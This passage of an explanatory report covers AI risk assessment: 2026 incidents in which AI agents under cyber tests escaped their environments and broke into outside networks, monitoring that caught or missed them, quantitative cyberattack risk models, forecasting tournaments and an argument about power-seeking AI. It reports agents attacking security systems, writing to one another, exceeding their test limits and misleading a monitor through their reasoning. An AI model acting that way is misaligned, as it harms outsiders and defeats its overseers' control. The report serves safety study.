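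Anthropic also revised its explanation of its models' attacks. In July it treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5 with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

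People can just as easily read too much into what an agent writes. *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, a blog post by a threat-modelling consultant, criticises early news accounts of notes that an agent had apparently left for "future versions of itself". The consultant argues that the notes may just have been working notes to make up for limited memory. If so, a safeguard against agents conspiring would be unnecessary for them. In this incident, though, METR found that many agents were writing to one another.

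The published threat models had covered the general danger but not these cases. OpenAI had listed undermining safeguards among its research categories in April 2025, but it was still developing threat models for those categories. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same misalignment when it released earlier models, and it did not consider the incidents a new kind of failure. But it had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Meta's Cyber 1 describes a similar outcome, an automated break-in at a company, but the purpose of that break-in is ransom and theft.

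The companies had also applied many of their safeguards to their public products but not to their tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models were running with reduced safeguards during the tests. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Anthropic likewise found that filters built for one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents that it studied in depth. Testers usually remove such filters to see the full extent of what a model can do. Removing them is reasonable if the main threat is a malicious customer and the test environment is sealed, but in these incidents the danger came from the test itself.

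The frameworks' containment measures had a related gap. Stelling and colleagues describe them as protection against someone stealing a model or the model copying itself elsewhere. In these incidents, the models stayed on their companies' computers and sent commands to other people's. A security team guarding its own company's secrets could easily overlook the need to protect outsiders' networks.

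OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. Its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that security controls must be independent of one another. The warehouse's controls were not independent, because the stop order and the backup switch shared a router.

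### Dangers missing from the list

Critics of threat modelling say that a list of scenarios covers only what its writers imagined. The review of the frameworks supports this criticism, since hardly any company had a process for finding unfamiliar risks. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* discusses how even familiar risks can be left out if they don't fit a company's priorities. The experiment with the car that would not start suggests that readers won't make up for the omissions, because people give too little weight to causes missing from a list.

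Defenders reply that a threat model is never finished, and that regular open-ended exercises and incident reports extend it. Disclosures from the summer of 2026 are good examples. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other companies to search their own records. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that this search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

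Both companies turned the incidents into tests. OpenAI's test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

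These results are encouraging, but a company that trains and tests its models against the last incident may mostly learn whether it has fixed the problem behind that incident. Anthropic also noted that its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse.

Live monitoring depends less on anticipating the particular case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a different weakness, and the monitors flagged it within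 15 minutes. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Companies also run exercises before an accident happens. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents that they should not be able to reach. Such exercises can reveal new routes to a failure that OpenAI already fears, but they are less likely to reveal a new kind of failure, because OpenAI chose the goals in advance. Testers could instead look for anything alarming, but this is slower and harder to score.

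Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported signs of trouble before the breach, and the consultant's blog post quotes news reports that OpenAI's employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the output of their tests. Learning from incidents would come too late for the disasters that RAND studied, unless smaller failures gave a warning first.

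METR has called for independent investigators to examine serious incidents in more depth. As The Decoder reports, it wants them to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. To answer the last question, investigators have to vary the circumstances and rerun the model, which gives them new scenarios based on a real incident.

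## Putting numbers on a cyberattack scenario

None of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI reviewed had published a probability or a cost for any of its scenarios. In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers tried to supply such figures in two papers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI wants such models to be central to AI risk management, so its researchers are testing a method they advocate.

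The team started with cyberattacks because criminals already use AI for them and because most of the damage can be measured in dollars. Published lists of attackers, targets and attack types gave 560 combinations. The team dropped the unrealistic ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence targets), favoured attacks that have happened often, and kept only those where AI was likely to help. The nine that remained range from an amateur's fraudulent emails to the theft of weapons designs by a leading state.

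Each scenario then needs four numbers: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage caused by each success. Their product is the expected loss per year.

### A baseline without AI

Suppose ten criminal gangs each make ten attempts a year to lock the files of companies in a small country and demand a ransom. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each successful attempt costs the victim $1 million.

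100 × 0.05 × $1 million = $5 million a year

A fault tree can break down the 5%. It starts from the harm and works backwards to the causes, joined by AND where all of them are necessary and by OR where any one is enough. Here the gang has to get into the company's network AND the company's backups have to fail. The gang can get in with a stolen password, which works 10% of the time, OR through a flaw in the software, which works 17% of the time. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one works is

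1 − 0.9 × 0.83 ≈ 0.25

The backups fail 20% of the time, and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

An event tree runs forwards from a single event and branches at each safeguard. Of the gangs' 100 attempts, 75 fail to get into the network, 20 get in but fail because the company has working backups, and 5 succeed. The tree shows the 20 partial successes, which a count of successful attacks leaves out. If each of those 20 companies spends $50,000 on cleaning up, the yearly loss is $6 million rather than $5 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their models, which treat each step of an attack as either a complete success or a complete failure.

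Their baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies has the same form as the invented one. They estimated that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success costs about $0.8 million, which comes to $102 million a year. As a check, they scaled up the gangs' implied ransom income to cover all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million in ransoms that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024.

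The baseline has to describe a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, so that the next figure can be compared with it.

### Adding AI

Now suppose the gangs use AI. They work faster and make 150 attempts a year between them, and they get into the network 40% of the time instead of 25%. The backups still fail 20% of the time, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

150 × 0.08 × $1 million = $12 million a year

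The loss is 2.4 times the baseline, because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and each is 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

Nobody can look up figures like 150 and 40% for a newly released AI model, so Murray and colleagues tie them to benchmark scores. They used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which is built from real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty. For several of them, they asked experts how many attempts a gang would make if it had full access to an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The answers form a table that converts a new model's test results into a value for each parameter.

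The answers came from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop led by skilled forecasters, and then made new estimates on their own. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

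That was too much work to repeat for the other eight models, so the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

A benchmark score is only one input to a risk estimate. Suppose the companies in the invented case test their backups more often, and the backups then fail 10% of the time instead of 20%. An attempt now succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the yearly loss falls from $12 million to $6 million. The AI's benchmark score doesn't change, because the benchmark tasks don't involve the companies' backups. The tasks also don't involve police, ransom negotiators or the number of people willing to commit the crime.

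Some parts of an attack have little to do with either benchmark. For example, neither tests how well an AI negotiates a ransom. The team used Cybench for this anyway and acknowledged that it was a poor fit.

### From single values to ranges

The $12 million comes from three guesses, and an expert would be unsure of each. Suppose the expert is 90% confident in the ranges below.

| Parameter | Best guess | 90% range | Yearly loss (90% range) if the expert knew this parameter exactly |
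|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 150 | 100 to 225 | $2.1 million to $69 million |
| Chance of success | 8% | 4% to 16% | $2.3 million to $63 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.2 million to $5 million | $5.4 million to $27 million |

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each parameter, favouring values near the best guess, and multiplies the values together. One draw might be 120 attempts, an 11% chance of success and $3 million in damage, which makes $39.6 million. The next might be 190 attempts, 5% and $0.4 million, which makes $3.8 million. After many thousands of draws, the results show how likely each level of loss is. Here, 90% of the results fall between about $2 million and $72 million.

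For a product this simple, a formula gives the same answer. Each range runs from the best guess divided by some factor to the best guess multiplied by it, and the factors are 1.5, 2 and 5. If the logarithm of each parameter follows a bell curve, the factor F for the yearly loss satisfies

(ln F)² = (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)² = 0.16 + 0.48 + 2.59 = 3.23

so F is about 6. Damage contributes 2.59 of the 3.23, or 80% of the spread, while the number of attempts contributes 5%. Someone with money for one study should therefore find out what attacks cost. Counting attempts more carefully would barely narrow the range.

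The draws average about $22 million, well above the $12 million from multiplying the best guesses, because a few draws combine many attempts with very high damage. An insurer that charged the companies a total of $12 million a year would probably go bankrupt.

The proportional increase in losses from AI can be estimated more precisely than the total loss. If AI changes only the number of attempts and their chance of success, the uncertain damage per successful attack is a factor in both the $5 million baseline and the $12 million estimate with AI, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. If the baseline's attempts and success rate are also known exactly, the 90% range is that AI multiplies the loss by 1.1 to 5.4. That range is still wide, but its upper end is about five times its lower end, compared with 36 times for the total loss.

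### When steps depend on one another

The steps of an attack can share a cause, as the failures of the warehouse's stop order and backup switch did. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which arrows show which events or quantities influence which others, together with the probabilities for each. Suppose that an attack has two steps and that half of all attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker completes each step 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds half the time, so someone who assumed independence would put the chance of completing both at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In the network, arrows run from skill to both steps, and the probability is

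0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

An attacker who has completed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones, and so completes the second 82% of the time.

Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts how likely each step is once the attacker has completed the one before. The product of these probabilities is then correct, provided the experts answer the question as asked. In the simulation, each draw takes all its values from the same expert, because an expert who gives a high estimate for one parameter may well give high estimates for the rest.

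They left out other connections to keep the models manageable. For example, more criminals will attempt an attack that usually works, but the models don't include this link. In the invented case, suppose AI is equally likely to be a modest help, with 100 attempts at a 4% success rate, or a great help, with 200 attempts at 12%. The averages are still 150 attempts and 8%, but the expected number of successes is the average of 4 and 24, which is 14 rather than 12, and the expected loss is $14 million.

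If testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI hides them, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every risk estimate based on them, across all nine models. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other in a fuller model.

### Results of the nine models

Murray and colleagues ran their models for two levels of AI capability. The lower level was the best available in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench exercises it attempted and the best agent found 12.5% of the BountyBench flaws. The higher level was an AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. OpenAI has since judged that its model Astra could cause severe harm through cyberattacks, so the higher level is probably closer to what AI can do in December 2026.

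With late-2025 AI, the expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most when amateurs sent fraudulent emails, because AI can already write personalised messages and research the recipients. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four parameters accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the simulated experts' estimates gave a yearly loss of between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion with late-2025 AI, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion with the more capable AI. Each range leaves a 5% chance of a lower loss and a 5% chance of a higher one. The most likely values were $103 million and $196 million. The baseline of $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, so their closeness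 does not show that AI made no difference.

The nine human experts, who worked only on this scenario, expected AI to increase the loss much more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. All the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The human estimates may instead be too high, since nobody knows the true figures.

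In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the expected loss, partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The reduction was also partly an artifact of the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented case, replacing the range for damage with exactly $1 million would cut the average loss from $22 million to $13.5 million.

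All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do nothing new in response. The first assumption is too pessimistic for an AI like Astra, whose most advanced abilities OpenAI restricts. The team justified it on the grounds that people still regularly got around the safeguards on leading AI systems, and suggested adding a fifth parameter for access as safeguards improve. It also expected defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers.

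### Nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries have used these tools for decades. Nuclear engineers use event trees to trace how an accident could unfold and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system is to fail. They also use expert elicitation where there are too few records. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

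Touzet and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would have to build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits fixed in advance before allowing a system's release. How much risk to accept would remain a political decision.

They also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees, which are requirements a design must meet however unlikely the failure is. For example, a nuclear reactor's safety systems must still work if any single component in them breaks, and a twin-engined airliner must be able to continue its take-off if an engine fails late in the run. Such rules protect people even when somebody has badly underestimated a probability, so they are most valuable where an error would be catastrophic.

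Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but firm guarantees are hard to give for a system that developers train rather than design part by part. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe. Until this succeeds, most firm guarantees will have to come from the AI's surroundings. If a company keeps a copy of its files on disks disconnected from any network, no remote attacker can delete that copy, however capable the attacker's AI is. The company still needs probabilities for everything else, such as the disks failing or the gang publishing what it stole. These guarantees also depend on people getting the details right. AI companies, for example, believed that their models could not reach the internet during tests until the break-ins of 2026.

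### Sparse data, guesswork and new kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues raise most of the objections to their method themselves. The first is that the data are incomplete, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. The team estimated the number of attempts a ransomware gang makes in a year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200.

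The researchers give ranges and have an outside expert review every baseline. In one test of this process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a reviewer was checking, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but a reviewer may still share any mistaken beliefs the researchers have about the other nine.

The estimates of AI's effect rest on even less evidence, because no records connect benchmark scores with crime. One of the nine experts gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues reply that nuclear power also relies on expert judgment. That comparison is only partly convincing, because nuclear experts judge equipment whose design they can study, whereas these experts had to judge how criminals would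 behave with a hypothetical AI. Murray and colleagues would prefer trials that compare attackers with and without AI, but these are expensive, impossible to run for espionage by a leading state, and uninformative about AI that does not exist yet.

A further worry is false precision. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially when they look exact, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions yet. They defend publishing the figures, arguing that experts can then find exactly where they disagree. And if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers have to revise it.

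This is a good argument for numbers in general, but it works less well for ranges this wide. Losses from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies could rise tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion a year, without leaving the range for late-2025 AI. The wide ranges avoid false precision, but they make the model hard to refute. Even a clear change in losses would be hard to interpret because AI and criminals' methods are changing at the same time, as Murray and colleagues concede.

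New kinds of attack are a more basic problem. If an attack has never happened, its baseline is zero, and multiplying that baseline still gives zero. All nine scenarios have human attackers and resemble past cases. Murray and colleagues admitted this bias but thought it might be acceptable, since new kinds of attack would probably account for a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. The team may still have been right about those 12 months if risk is measured in dollars, but a company that relied on the nine models would have had no reason to prepare for that break-in.

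Rare disasters are hard to account for, even when their type is familiar, because the method asks experts about average damage and few people can work out in their heads how much a very unlikely catastrophe adds to an average. In the invented case, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $20 billion attack would add $20 million to the expected yearly loss, nearly as much as the $22 million from all ordinary attacks combined. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

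The team also proposes a way to check its work without waiting for crime statistics. Before other researchers run a trial of how much AI helps people with a hacking task, the team would use its models to predict the result and record the prediction.

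## Forecasting tournaments and the probability of catastrophe

Forecasting tournaments test predictions on a much larger scale than SaferAI's researchers plan to. Many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score the forecasts against what happens. Psychologists have learned from tournaments who forecasts well over a few months and what training helps. They have been much less successful at settling how likely AI is to kill everyone.

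### Scoring a forecast

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the same squared penalty that the warehouse forecaster faced, added up over every possible outcome. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says that an event has a 90% chance of happening, and so a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is

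(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q = p, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

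A good score requires two skills. Calibration means that events to which a forecaster gives 30% happen about 30% of the time. Resolution means telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella, and scores 0.42 on average. Another forecaster, who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.18.

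### Scenario training against probability training

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events from 2011. The Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped to lead, won the competition. It also ran experiments on its forecasters. In the first year it randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training, and to different ways of working.

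Each training module took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think up new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence.

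The average Brier scores below are for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of a question.

| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44, then 0.31 | 0.41, then 0.29 | 0.40, then 0.29 |
| Alone, but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42, then 0.30 | 0.39, then 0.28 | 0.36, then 0.23 |
| In teams | 0.42, then 0.22 | 0.36, then 0.24 | 0.35, then 0.19 |

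Mellers and colleagues also scored the middle two weeks. The simple average of the error across all three periods and all three ways of working was 0.36 without training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training, reductions of about 5% and 13%. Their test statistics imply that scenario training beat no training by about 0.2 standard deviations, and that probability training beat scenario training by a further 0.14. These effects are small but respectable for 45 minutes of training. The two kinds of training may have had more similar effects over the project's four years, since Collins, in *Better forecasting*, puts the improvement at around 10% for both.

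Scenario training helped, but it taught participants to consider several futures and keep their probabilities consistent. The experiment didn't test whether writing or reading one long, detailed scenario makes anyone more accurate. Its questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average.

Teamwork and talent improved accuracy more than training did. The project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. In the second year they scored 0.25 in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last (lower is better), compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for untrained people working alone. They also updated their forecasts more often, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while most people made fewer than two.

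Good forecasting methods can still do badly on a single question. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

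Tetlock had earlier found that scenarios could make forecasts worse. In a project that lasted almost 20 years, he asked political experts for probabilities and compared them with events. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts in one exercise whether Canada would break up over Quebec, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of ill feeling, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, the kind of inflation that support theory predicts.

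The most open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes because they drew on many ideas, did worst. Foxes were normally better forecasters than hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, but the foxes' probabilities for the scenarios added up to 2.09. When they scaled these back to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Apparently, people who can easily imagine how each scenario might happen are the most likely to overestimate the probability of all of them. The later training warned against this mistake, which may be one reason it did some good.

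### Superforecasters and specialists on extinction

Forecasting tournaments work because forecasters find out how accurate they were. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that tournaments are therefore poorly suited to existential risk, where this feedback comes slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to adapt the format in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release.

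The participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages, with prizes for good written arguments. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. It asked people to predict the other participants' forecasts and rewarded those who came closest.

Hadshar and the institute reported the median forecasts about AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

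| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

AI specialists gave a probability of extinction by 2100 eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of paid argument did not materially change either group's view. They suggest that people mostly look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

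The discussion may also have been poor. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants described hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed were hardly typical, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

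Reciprocal scoring did not settle who was right. People who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction, and the top fifth of the AI specialists, only five people, gave a median of just 0.24% by 2100. Superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another's answers well, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years. The method rewards knowing the consensus, so forecasters lose no points for an error that everyone shares.

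A survey after the tournament asked both groups to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the economy just as profoundly. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% and 7%. The specialists' median for 2100 was thus about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, while for 2200 it was little more than twice as high. Much of the disagreement was apparently about when such AI would arrive and how long its effects would take, and less of it was about whether AI could ever kill everyone.

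### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, these forecasts get Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, both very poor on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

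Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one of which assumed no change and the other that current trends would continue.

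The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of any long-term risk. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars therefore adds little support to the 0.38% estimate, and the specialists' better guesses about mathematics add little to their 3%. However, the AI results justify moving the superforecasters' estimate some way towards the 1% they gave on the assumption that very capable AI arrives by 2070.

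More recent forecasters have predicted benchmark results more accurately. In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of the year. Most were early in their careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

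| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

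The forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models, giving 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.32, 0.245 and 0.98. The average is 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. Three questions about one company's decisions are too few to prove anything, but the forecasters found test scores easier to predict than dangers. Many of them had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons.

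Here too, people who expected AI to match humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The AI 2027 team's grades likewise measure how fast AI is progressing and do not test the scenario's ending.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and has begun to collect forecasts from AI systems too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the institute's AI forecasters put the probability of around a billion deaths at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The AI forecasts are similar to the experts' but only weakly confirm them, because the AI systems search the web and can read what the experts wrote.

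Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it has yet to be established how well this success carries over to less ordinary ones. Questions about extinction are among the least ordinary.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Most tournament forecasters estimate an overall probability and then explain it. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead split one scenario into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. The scenario concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Hadshar lists the first four premises with Carlsmith's probabilities. The last column below shows in how many of 1,000 imagined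 futures each premise would be the first false one.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Futures in which the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 350 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 130 |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 312 |
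| Some systems do seek power in this way, with effects such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 73 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 81 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 3 |

The chain holds to the end in the remaining 51 futures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith put the chance that people permanently lose control of their future at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. This could happen without human extinction, so his estimate is not directly comparable with the tournament's.

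The layout makes it easier to see which premise people disagree about. For example, someone who looks at the AI of December 2026, raises the probability of the first premise to 95% and leaves the others unchanged gets a total of 7.5%.

Critics object that long chains push estimates too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and cites an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each about a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

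The reasoning behind the 2% forecast had a flaw, although one surprise does not refute the forecast itself. A candidate who survives the early stages has turned out to be stronger than expected, so the probabilities of surviving later stages should rise. If the probabilities for successive stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, their product would have been 14%. The premises about AI are connected in a similar way. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, they are probably hard to control, which makes the next premise more likely too.

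People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, which lowers the combined probability they give to a long chain of steps. Ten steps at 99% each have a combined probability of about 90%, but ten steps at 90% each have one of only about 35%.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. In 312 of Carlsmith's futures, the chain breaks because safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones, but a careless company might still build a dangerous one. The chain also excludes catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause.

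The reply is that these faults lie in particular estimates and can be corrected. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them is right if he fully imagined the earlier premises coming true when he estimated each one. Anyone can add the missing routes as separate chains, although Tetlock's studies of experts show that adding up many routes can inflate the total. An overall guess that doesn't split up the scenario is no safer, because it is open to the conjunction fallacy.

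Forecasters can use each method to check the other. Someone whose overall estimate is 30% but whose chain of premises gives 5% has to identify which premise was given too low a probability or which route to catastrophe the chain leaves out. If they can do neither, they have a reason to lower the 30%.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy
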